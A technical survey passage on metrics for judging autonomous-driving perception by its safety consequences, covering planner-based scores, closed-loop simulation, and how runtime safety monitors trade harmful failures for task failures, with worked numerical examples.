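Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) covers steering. Let c be the sideways distance between the centres of the two vehicles that would let them pass, d the sideways distance they will have if nobody steers, and T the time left to steer. Then

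$$\text{LEA} = \frac{2\,(c - |d|)}{T^2}$$

or zero if |d| is already at least c. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, with a margin of half a metre, need a c of 2.3 metres. If the missed car is 0.7 metres off-centre, LEA is 0.8 m/s² with two seconds left and 3.2 with one. In one recorded miss of a car in the same lane, MDR reached its cap while LEA was only about 0.5 m/s², so a slight swerve would have been enough. The formula does not check whether the next lane was free.

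### Three detection pipelines compared

Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to three published pipelines, each a detector whose output is linked over time into tracks. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion adds cameras. These are the results for cars on nuScenes:

| Pipeline | Phantom tracks | Total FSR, m/s | Missed-car tracks | Total MDR, m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
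| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but its phantoms lasted longer and so caused about 50% more needless braking in total. Counting false positives would therefore have ranked these two pipelines in the wrong order. BEVFusion is far better than both on phantoms but worse than both on misses, so choosing between it and the other two depends on how much needless braking one would accept to avoid one overdue emergency stop. Keeping the totals for phantoms and misses separate at least makes this trade-off visible.

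The pipelines' order changed on a second dataset, Argoverse 2, where AB3DMOT's phantoms required less than half as much braking as CenterPoint's. The order may also depend on the confidence threshold, because all three pipelines used the same low value of 0.1, and the same score can correspond to different probabilities of being correct in differently calibrated detectors.

Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the criticality thresholds, which for the mildest class are an MDR of 2 m/s² and an FSR of 1 m/s.

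FSR is expressed in units of speed, but it doesn't measure the speed a car would lose. AB3DMOT's worst phantom scored 200 m/s (720 km/h), equivalent to 20 seconds of braking at the cap. The recorded car never reacted to the phantom, so each new frame requires the braking again. The software also averages the required braking only over the frames that need any, then multiplies that average by the phantom's whole lifetime. A phantom that lasts 20 seconds and requires braking at 2 m/s² in a single half-second frame therefore scores 40 m/s, although that braking would slow a car by only 1 m/s.

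### Critical misses that were off the vehicle's path

A missed car counted as critical if the MDR was at least 4 m/s². On nuScenes, roughly 90% of the critical misses were cars more than 1.75 metres to the side of the vehicle's path, and half were more than about 20 metres to the side. Many of these cars were probably in other lanes or on other roads.

They count as critical because of the test that selects which objects to score. The test draws an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position and enlarges it over time to cover every acceleration the vehicle might make. With a sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the half-width of the ellipse grows from 0.9 metres to 25.9 metres in five seconds. Two cars driving side by side 50 metres apart would therefore count as a possible collision. Once the test flags a pair, the MDR formula uses only distances and speeds along the direction of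 travel, as though the object were straight ahead.

A stricter test, which extrapolates a single path for each vehicle, reduced the number of critical misses of cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47. The figure of 47 may be too low, because the test leaves out collisions that would happen only if someone later turned or changed speed. Neither test uses lanes or a map. The number of dangerous misses in these recordings could differ by a factor of about 60 depending on a modelling choice, which is a good reason to use the scores only for finding cases to inspect.

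### Comparing plans

A planner may not react to an error at all, and the measures above take no account of that. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, ran a planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their planner is a neural network that learned from recorded trajectories. It divides the surroundings into squares of 30 centimetres and gives the probability that the car will be in each square at each moment of roughly the next four seconds. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

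$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t}\sum_{s} P_t(s)\,\ln\frac{P_t(s)}{Q_t(s)}$$

P<sub>t</sub>(s) is the probability that the planner assigns to square s at time t when given the true objects, and Q<sub>t</sub>(s) is the probability when given the detected ones. PKL is zero for a perfect detector and for one that misses only people in a car park who would not have affected the planner's output.

PKL measures how much a perception error changes the plan, but not whether the new plan is more dangerous. Suppose the planner can only stop or drive on. A pedestrian is in the road, and with the true objects the planner stops with a probability of 90%. The detector misses her, and the probability falls to 10%. PKL is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the road is empty and a phantom raises the probability of stopping from 10% to 90%, PKL is again 1.76, although the first error could kill someone and the second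 might only waste time. PKL also depends on the planner being right. If the planner would have hit the pedestrian even with perfect information, and missing her doesn't change its plan, PKL is zero.

Philion and colleagues tested PKL against human judgement. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. They asked online workers which of two sets of detections was more dangerous, and 79% of the 730 responses agreed with PKL. This is decent evidence that PKL uses context sensibly, although some comments suggested that workers had not understood the task. Most of the detections with the worst PKL included objects close to the car that did not exist.

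The driving situation can affect a PKL score more than the detector does. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that one detector had an average PKL of 0.13 when the car was standing still and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, although its average precision was almost the same (0.49 and 0.51). The planner also had no destination, so at a junction it had no information about whether the car was supposed to turn.

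Comparing only the final plans can miss perception errors that nearly changed the planner's decision. In an example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023), phantoms near the car drastically changed the planner's internal costs, but it still chose nearly the same path, so PKL stayed close to zero. Li and Yang propose measuring the change in the costs instead. That measure would flag such errors, but they have not yet had any consequence for the car.

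### Separating too little braking from too much

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Ho (2026) fed detections to a simple controller that keeps its speed, slows down or brakes hard, and scored its decisions. Their loss function has separate terms for braking less than the true scene requires and for braking needlessly, so it can distinguish these two errors, which PKL scores alike.

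One study compared each detector's results with its results on higher-resolution images. On one set of 3,376 nuScenes frames, the higher resolution changed the controller's loss in only 273, and the decision got worse in 40% of those. Across all the study's datasets and planners, between 34% and 62% of the affected decisions got worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus that it had missed at the lower resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software placed it in the path, and the car braked hard unnecessarily.

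On all 850 nuScenes scenes, braking too little accounted for 60% of the added loss. That share fell to 23% when the researchers recalculated the required braking to allow for the vehicle ahead braking too, and needless braking then made up most of the rest. So an engineer could conclude that the sharper images mainly cause danger or mainly cause delay, depending on how cautiously the required braking is calculated.

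The results also depend on the planner. Among 79 frames in which better images changed the results of two different planners, they helped one and hurt the other in 40. Pham Cong and Ho tested how well PKL carries over by letting it choose which fifth of the frames to process at high resolution. The table shows what share of the greatest possible improvement it achieved:

| How the decisions were judged | Random choice | Choice by PKL |
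|---|---|---|
| PKL's own planner, against its plan with the true objects | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| The same planner, against the path the car really drove | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| The braking controller | 0.12 | 0.24 |

PKL performs very well when its own planner defines the right answer, but only modestly well otherwise. A company using planner-based evaluation should therefore run it with the planner it intends to put in the car.

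Researchers can also use a planner to find in advance where a missed object would matter. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert hypothetical objects at many positions around the car and record which positions change the car's action. For a braking controller, these positions form a corridor ahead of the car that depends on its speed. If the car is already braking hard, no position changes its action, because no stronger action exists. The researchers use these positions to decide which parts of the image to examine closely, but the positions could also be used to separate misses that matter from those that don't. Their simulated driving test counts needless hard braking, missed braking and preventable collisions separately. They describe it as a test of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

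### Whether the predicted box covers the near side

A detector can find an object but still get its position dangerously wrong. Ordinary overlap scores treat reporting a truck one metre too far away the same as reporting it one metre too close, although the first error may make the car brake too late and the second makes it stop early.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, ask whether the predicted box fully covers the side of the object that faces the vehicle. Their "uncompromising spatial constraints" (USC) have two parts. Seen from the vehicle, the predicted box must enclose the true one, and seen from above, it must not lie further away. The score is a product:

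$$\text{USC} = \frac{\text{Area}(P \cap G)}{\text{Area}(G)} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{g_i}{\max(p_i,\, g_i)}\right)^{1/3}$$

P and G are the predicted and the true box as they appear from the vehicle. The g<sub>i</sub> are the distances to the true box's nearest, leftmost and rightmost points, and the p<sub>i</sub> are the same distances for the predicted box. Suppose the true points of a truck are 10, 10.5 and 11 metres away, and the predicted ones are each a metre further. The second factor is then 0.91. If the predicted box also covers only 90% of the truck's outline, USC is 0.82. A box placed a metre too close that covers the whole outline scores 1. (A later paper by the same researchers prints the distance ratio in a form that can never fall below 1, which would not penalize a box for being too far away.)

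USC applies only to objects the detector has found and does not penalize oversized boxes. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with NDS, which accounts for misses and false positives, and call the result NDS-USC in their later work.

### A simulated car park

To check whether these scores predict collisions, Liao and colleagues simulated a car that parks itself while a pedestrian crosses its path. The car brakes fully if it detects anything within its braking distance. They ran 12 camera detectors 100 times each and correlated each score with the collision rate, again ignoring the sign:

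| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Mean USC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

The order makes sense because USC captures badly placed boxes, NDS captures pedestrians the detector misses completely, and collisions can result from either. The size of the advantage is much less certain. If the 12 detectors were independent, the 95% interval around 0.925 would run from about 0.75 to 0.98, and the interval around 0.699 from about 0.21 to 0.91. They were not independent, because ten were retrained versions of a single model, and five of those ten used a training method designed to make boxes cover objects better.

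The simulation also counted only collisions, so the correlation gives no information about task failures, such as a car that never parks because it keeps braking for objects that aren't there.

### Training a detector to put near edges first

USC cannot rank two boxes that both satisfy its constraints. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao and colleagues also use a graded measure, ego-centric intersection over union (EC-IoU). It modifies the ordinary overlap ratio by giving more weight to the parts of the true object closest to the vehicle:

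$$\text{EC-IoU} = \frac{A_w(P \cap G)}{A_w(G) + A(P) - A(P \cap G)}$$

A is the ordinary area seen from above, and A<sub>w</sub> is that area with each point weighted by (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)<sup>α</sup>. For a truck five metres long whose centre is ten metres ahead, an α of 4 gives the near end a weight of 3.2 and the far end 0.4.

The weighting can change a comparison considerably. One test compared a lidar detector with and without sensors mounted at the roadside. From the vehicle's viewpoint, these sensors raised average precision from 57.0% to 67.5%, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% when EC-IoU was used to decide which detections counted as correct. The roadside sensors helped the detector find objects, but with them it tended to place objects slightly too far from the vehicle, which nearly cancelled the benefit under EC-IoU.

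Liao and colleagues then added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a network that turns camera images into detected objects and a planned path. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell by nearly 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. Overall detection quality dropped slightly, from an NDS of 52.4% to 51.5%, so better overall detection does not explain the lower collision rate.

The researchers checked whether the planned paths would have hit other road users in nuScenes recordings, but no car drove those paths, even in simulation. *PrismAD* (2026) uses the same calculation and classes it as open-loop evaluation, in which the car's plan has no effect on what its cameras record next. In closed-loop evaluation, the car carries out its plan, and the simulator generates the next scene from the car's new position. The closed-loop test in *PrismAD* gives full marks for avoiding a collision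 and partial marks for reducing the impact speed, so the score also reflects the severity of a collision.

### When the car acts on its own plan

A better open-loop score can come with more collisions. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, retrained a published planner in the usual way and raised its open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809. In closed-loop simulation, however, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. If every collision counts as a failure, failures without a collision fell from 13.4% to 9.7%. Retraining replaced some task failures with harmful ones, and the change would have looked minor from the success rate alone.

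They traced the problem to replanning. The score is calculated over each whole planned path, but the car follows only the beginning before making a new plan. If that first part is slightly too fast, the score hardly changes, but the car repeats the error in every plan and it accumulates.

Closed-loop results also depend on the planner. In the same study, two planners given perfect object positions succeeded in 89.7% and 56.8% of test events. Because the second planner drove poorly even with perfect input, a test that uses it might show little difference between a good detector and a poor one.

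In the driving experiment by Schreier and colleagues, planner-based measures predicted collisions less well than ordinary detection metrics. The average distance between the paths planned with true and with detected objects correlated at 0.770 with the number of collisions, against 0.903 for average precision and 0.907 for NDS. This is surprising because the comparison used the same planner that drove the car. One possible reason is that the measure weights a cautious change of path as heavily as a dangerous one. But with only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval around 0.770 runs from about 0.44 to 0.92, so this ranking of the measures could be due to chance.

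The link is even weaker for single decisions. Pham Cong and Ho continued 70 simulated drives from points where better images had changed the loss, and the outcome after eight seconds agreed with the original assessment in 57% of them. The interval, 40% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers complete driving policies rather than detectors, found an even poorer match between offline errors and simulated driving than earlier studies had.

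Open-loop measures remain popular because they are cheap. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate their offline scores and three days to drive one detector through all the routes. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | Limit stated by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSR, MDR and LEA | Recordings with labelled objects | Lanes, and how the planner responds | Suitable for finding failures to study, not for certifying safety |
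| PKL | Labelled recordings and a trained planner | Whether a changed plan is more dangerous | Should not be the only measure |
| Loss of a single decision | Labelled recordings, a planner and a loss function | What happens after the decision | No established link to closed-loop driving |
| USC and EC-IoU | Labelled boxes | Speed, and objects the detector never found | No score yet at which a detector is good enough to use |
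| Closed-loop simulation | A simulator and a complete driving system | Whatever the simulator does not reproduce | Results with one planner may not hold for another |

### From a correlation to a number of accidents

Liao and colleagues go a step further and estimate how many collisions better perception would prevent. They assume that an intersection with some automated vehicles has 5.48 collisions a year, and that roadside sensors raise the detection score by 7.5 points. To convert points into collisions, they use the formula for the slope of a regression line:

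$$\Delta = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{collisions}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}} \times 7.5 = 0.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{5.48}}{5} \times 7.5 = 2.81$$

The correlation ρ of 0.8 is rounded down from a value based on the car park simulation. Subtracting the result leaves 2.67 collisions a year, roughly half as many.

The weak point is σ<sub>collisions</sub>, which should be the spread of collision rates between better and worse detectors. The square root of 5.48 is instead how much the yearly count would vary by chance with the same detector. The estimated yearly reduction therefore depends on how long collisions are counted. Over two years, the expected number of collisions is 10.96, and the same formula gives a reduction of 3.97, or 1.99 a year instead of 2.81. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies.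 Even with a correlation of 0.925, calculating the number of accidents prevented would require measuring how much collision rates differ between detectors on real roads.

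## Runtime monitors that exchange harmful failures for task failures

A runtime monitor looks for errors while the system runs and rejects an output that appears wrong before the planner acts on it. The system then has to manage without that output by stopping, slowing down or using a fallback. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a second learned model that receives the same inputs as the first and predicts how risky the first model's output is. If the predicted risk is high, the system can switch to an alternative or restrict what it does.

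If the delivery robot's detector has missed a pedestrian and the monitor stops the robot in time, a harmful failure becomes a task failure or a short delay. If the detector was right, the stop interrupts service without preventing harm. O'Brien and colleagues' Safety Function similarly exchanged harmful failures for task failures, but it altered the network's input by a fixed rule and did not check individual outputs.

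### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure the benefit and the cost of a monitor separately. They give every moment of a run a safety score and a mission score. The sum of the safety scores after a given output is that output's safety return, R<sup>S</sup>, and the sum of the mission scores is its mission return, R<sup>M</sup>. Over n test inputs, the three measures are

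$$\text{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f,m}(x_i) - R^S_{f}(x_i)\right)$$

$$\text{RH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{f,m}(x_i)\right)$$

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^M_{f}(x_i) - R^M_{f,m}(x_i)\right)$$

Here f is the learned model, m is the monitor and f* is a model that is always right. Safety Gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, Residual Hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost (AC) is the mission progress lost because of the monitor. SG and RH add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. Like ML Dependability, all three measures are valid only for the operating conditions the test inputs represent.

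For a plain classifier, the returns can be very simple. The safety return is 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the monitor rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images and gets 20 of them wrong:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | 72 | 5 |
| Monitor rejects | 8 | 15 |

Safety Gain is 0.15, Residual Hazard is 0.05 and Availability Cost is 0.08. Dividing Safety Gain and Residual Hazard by the share of wrong outputs gives the monitor's recall (15/20, or 75%) and its missed-error rate (5/20, or 25%). Dividing Availability Cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false-alarm rate (8/80, or 10%).

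If every accepted mistake caused harm and every rejection ended the task, the monitor would change 80 successes and 20 harmful failures into 72 successes, 23 task failures and 5 harmful failures. Availability Cost includes only the 8 task failures in which the monitor rejected a correct output, and excludes the 15 in which it rejected a mistake.

The scoring also treats all mistakes as equally dangerous, but Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit is worse than reading a 30 limit as a 20 limit.

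A monitor can achieve a high Safety Gain just by rejecting many outputs. Rejecting 23 of the 100 images at random would catch 4.6 of the 20 mistakes on average, so 15 should be compared with 4.6. In one of Guerin and colleagues' tests on small photographs, a simple monitor rejected 23% of all outputs and caught 23% of the mistakes, no better than chance. They had built this monitor only to demonstrate the measures.

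### A braking car and a landing drone

Guerin and colleagues also tried the measures on a simulated car with an emergency brake. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car stops if its detector places a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car as well if the image loses too much contrast or if a box appears suddenly in front of the car, which can indicate a phantom. They ran the scenario 53 times with smoke, sun glare, noise and other disturbances in the images, and scored the monitor in two ways:

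| Scored by | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard as measured by detector errors, with little downside. But it prevents only four of the eight accidents, and the lost driving time equals 80% of the run.

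The cost is so much higher because the first alarm stops the car for the rest of the 220-frame run. An Availability Cost of 0.065 means a false alarm in about one frame in 15. If these alarms came at random, the car would typically stop after about 15 frames and lose the other 205. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose much less time, but repeated hard braking could cause rear-end collisions, which the safety score leaves out because it counts only collisions with the pedestrian.

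Stopping is always safe in the car simulation, but not in Guerin and colleagues' third example, where a drone has lost track of its position over a city and has to land. A network labels each pixel of a low-resolution image, and the software uses these labels to propose circular landing sites without roads or buildings. The monitor re-examines each site at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

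The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when landing sites were judged individually (a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195), but only about a third when the drone's final landing place was judged (a Safety Gain of 0.108 and a Residual Hazard of 0.212). Judging sites individually ignores needless rejections, but rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no better option than a parachute descent onto a road. In some cases the Safety Gain was negative, so the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

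### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead look for inputs outside the model's scope, the set of inputs the model gets right.

In one example, an image classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Suppose a monitor that perfectly recognizes brightened images receives 1,000 images of each kind. It rejects all the brightened images, losing 804 correct outputs to remove 196 wrong ones. It also accepts all the ordinary images, including the 63 that the classifier gets wrong.

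It is also unclear how bright an image has to be before it counts as out-of-distribution. Model scope is more clearly defined, because each output is either right or wrong, but it is specific to one network. Replacing or retraining the network changes its scope and therefore the ideal monitor. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. They found that a monitor could be very good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety, and that testing monitors on this ability did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

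### Three monitors on a runway approach

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of monitor in a system that finds the runway in landing images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. The second compares four image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their ranges in the training data. The third checks whether the detector's internal values resemble those it produced when its output was correct.

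The detector made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results. They show what rejecting the same number of images at random would achieve, and how often the detector was wrong on the remaining images.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Gain from random rejection | Errors among accepted images |
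|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors rejected about half of the images on which the detector was wrong, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. However, they rejected 41% of all images, and random rejection at the same rate would have caught 41% of the mistakes. The detector was almost as likely to be wrong on an image that passed all three checks as on an unchecked one. Only the model-scope monitor did clearly better than chance.

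The comparison is a little unfair to the design-domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits of use whether or not the detector is right. An image also counted as wrong if the detected box did not fit the runway closely, a stricter standard than most tests apply.

The image-property monitor had a larger effect when the researchers corrupted the images, but mostly because it rejected nearly all of them. In the heaviest artificial fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images, and the monitor rejected 94% of those images. This may be acceptable, because fog is outside the system's design domain. By contrast, under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the model-scope monitor caught only about one in 17 of these errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

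In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of model scope. They break a landing network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns and separate those that track the runway from those that track style, such as haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns, mostly runway-related, to check whether the network has found enough relevant features in the image.

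On an artificial dataset, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means that given one image from inside the model's scope and one from outside, it ranks them correctly 96% of the time. The result is promising, but AUROC does not show how many good outputs the monitor would reject at the setting an airline would use. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls for monitoring a network's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs.

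### A monitor with a low cost and no gain

A low Availability Cost can be as misleading as a high Safety Gain. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents a monitor made of fuzzy rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to missed objects. People can read the rules and use them to specify the conditions in which a detector is reliable. The researchers tested the monitor in simulated operation on driving images and concluded that it improved safety more than other monitors while preserving availability.

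Their results do not support the first half of that conclusion. For misses that could make the vehicle hit a stopped car ahead, the fuzzy monitor had a Safety Gain of 0 and an Availability Cost of 0.032, meaning it rejected about 3% of the images without preventing any of the dangerous misses. The researchers attribute this to the small number of hazards left within the permitted conditions. That is plausible, since the test contained only about a dozen such hazards, but if so, the test provides no evidence that the monitor prevents harm.

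For missed objects of any kind, a monitor that accepted or rejected images at random had the highest Safety Gain, 0.202, while the fuzzy monitor scored 0.018. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor of the same detector, but the totals ranged from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between the monitors may not be meaningful.

### Classifiers that may abstain

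A classifier can also withhold its output when its confidence is low. Dependability engineers call a missing output an omission, and many systems already handle omissions. Railway components, for example, exchange messages in regular cycles. If a component sends no messages for several cycles, the system treats it as faulty and goes to a safe state.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, proposes classifiers that omit answers they are likely to get wrong. The paper divides the results into correct answers, remaining errors, omitted errors and omitted correct answers. The last three, measured as shares of all inputs, are the same quantities as Residual Hazard, Safety Gain and Availability Cost, respectively.

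Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name selective prediction. They usually report coverage, the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk, the average loss among those answers. In the example with 100 images, coverage is 77% and selective risk is 5/77, or 6.5%, compared with 20% without a monitor. Selective risk is harder to improve than Residual Hazard by simply answering less often, because rejecting inputs at random lowers Residual Hazard but leaves selective risk unchanged on average. However, selective risk does not count harm caused by a needless rejection, which is the drone's problem.

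Zoppi and colleagues measured how many answers a classifier must omit to reduce its errors by a given amount. A rate of omissions that is wasteful for one task can be close to ideal for another. On network-intrusion data, one classifier's errors fell from 12.33% to 2.25% of all inputs, but it omitted 24.45% of its answers, most of which would have been correct. On data about air and oil leaks in a control system, a different classifier's errors fell from 12.57% to 0.13%, and more than 99% of the omitted answers would have been wrong.

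The simplest rule, omitting any answer with confidence below 0.8, gave the worst results overall. Depending on the classifier, it omitted almost no answers or far too many. Confidence is also a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because neural networks can be highly confident about inputs that are nothing like their training data.

Whether a system can tolerate an omission depends on how long the omission lasts. A car that reads traffic signs can skip a few doubtful images if it still recognizes the sign early enough to brake. In the earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian at 50 km/h, the detector could omit its output for up to 2.1 seconds before a collision became unavoidable.

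Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, suggest giving a pedestrian detector two confidence thresholds instead of one. A score above the upper threshold means "yes", a score below the lower one means "no", and anything in between means "I do not know". Suppose the detector examines 40 images with a pedestrian and 60 without:

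| | Answered correctly | "I do not know" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No pedestrian | 48 | 12 | 60 |

Their main measures are then as follows:

- The prediction rate is the share of all images with a correct answer, 78/100 or 78%.
- The no-prediction rate is the share without an answer, 22%.
- The true-positive lost rate is the share of pedestrians without an answer, 10/40 or 25%.
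- The true-negative lost rate is the share of the other images without an answer, 12/60 or 20%.

The two lost rates are useful because stopping for an uncertain pedestrian and stopping for an uncertain lamp post differ in value. But the measures leave out wrong answers, which are the ones that can hurt someone. Gharib and Bondavalli treat wrong answers as negligible because developers are supposed to set the thresholds to keep them within a tolerable hazard rate. For the most demanding safety functions, that rate is below one hazard per 100 million hours. An ordinary test set is too small to show that a pair of thresholds achieves this rate, and the proposal includes no experiments.

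### Verified safety layers

All the monitors above can make errors that nobody has bounded. Simplex designs address this by pairing a complex component with a much simpler one that engineers can verify. In the original version, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and the simple controller takes over when the machine nears an unsafe state.

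*Perception Simplex* applies the same idea to obstacle detection. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain how it works and extend it. A conventional, unlearned algorithm searches lidar data for obstacles and brakes the car if the learned detector has missed one in a dangerous position. Engineers can prove that the algorithm will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

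$$y \ge kx + b$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres. Detection of an obstacle one metre tall is then guaranteed up to 40 metres away. By the stopping distances calculated earlier, the car could drive at 70 km/h on a dry road, because it needs 37 metres to stop. For an obstacle half a metre tall, the guarantee extends only to 15 metres, which is too short even at 50 km/h.

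The guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so it would not have covered the pedestrian in Tempe, who was walking across the road. It covers whether an obstacle exists but not what kind it is, and it does not cover a car that drifts out of its lane because of faulty lane detection.

Within those limits, the safety layer can still brake for obstacles that are not in the way. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use the learned system's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. They tested the designs in simulation with a stationary obstacle that the learned system always missed, with ten runs for each combination:

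| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| *Perception Simplex* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | 0 | 0 | 7 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both safety layers turned every harmful failure into a task failure. *Perception Simplex* also turned nine successes into task failures when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger. The runs ended once the car braked to a halt, so a car that could start again might have completed more routes. In a separate test, the safety layer sent the position of the missed obstacle to a planner that could choose a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

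Bansal and colleagues prove that the new design gives the same protection as the original when only obstacle detection fails. The new design makes a verified layer depend on an unverified one, which seems to defeat the verified layer's purpose, but they argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway and that the original guarantee never covered that case.

When both lane and obstacle detection fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the lane fault causes unsafe driving directly, f<sub>2</sub> the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f<sub>3</sub> the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe driving is f<sub>1</sub> with *Perception Simplex* and

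$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

with *Synergistic Simplex*. If the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the risk rises from 0.30 to 0.44, though without any safety layer it would be 0.65. How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. In the tested car, one network produced both outputs from the same cameras and lidar, so a low sun or heavy rain could plausibly cause both faults at once.

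### Retraining the monitored component

If a monitor prevents a known share of accidents, its coverage, it seems that developers could measure that share once and then improve the learned component as often as they like. The accident rate would be

$$\text{accidents per km} = \text{accidents per km without the monitor} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show why a runtime monitor can fail to turn harmful failures into task failures. The monitor's coverage depends on which dangerous situations the learned component creates, and retraining the component changes those situations.

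They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. A separate monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and brake in an emergency. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the same drives with it to see which crashes it would have prevented. The table compares the two safest versions, C2 and C5:

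| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, C5 clearly drove better than C2. With the monitor, C5 crashed slightly more often than C2 in normal traffic and 18% more often in heavier traffic. Averaged over all four levels of difficulty, the monitored car had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 with C5. A prediction that assumed unchanged coverage would have been 0.107 for C5, which is 39% too low.

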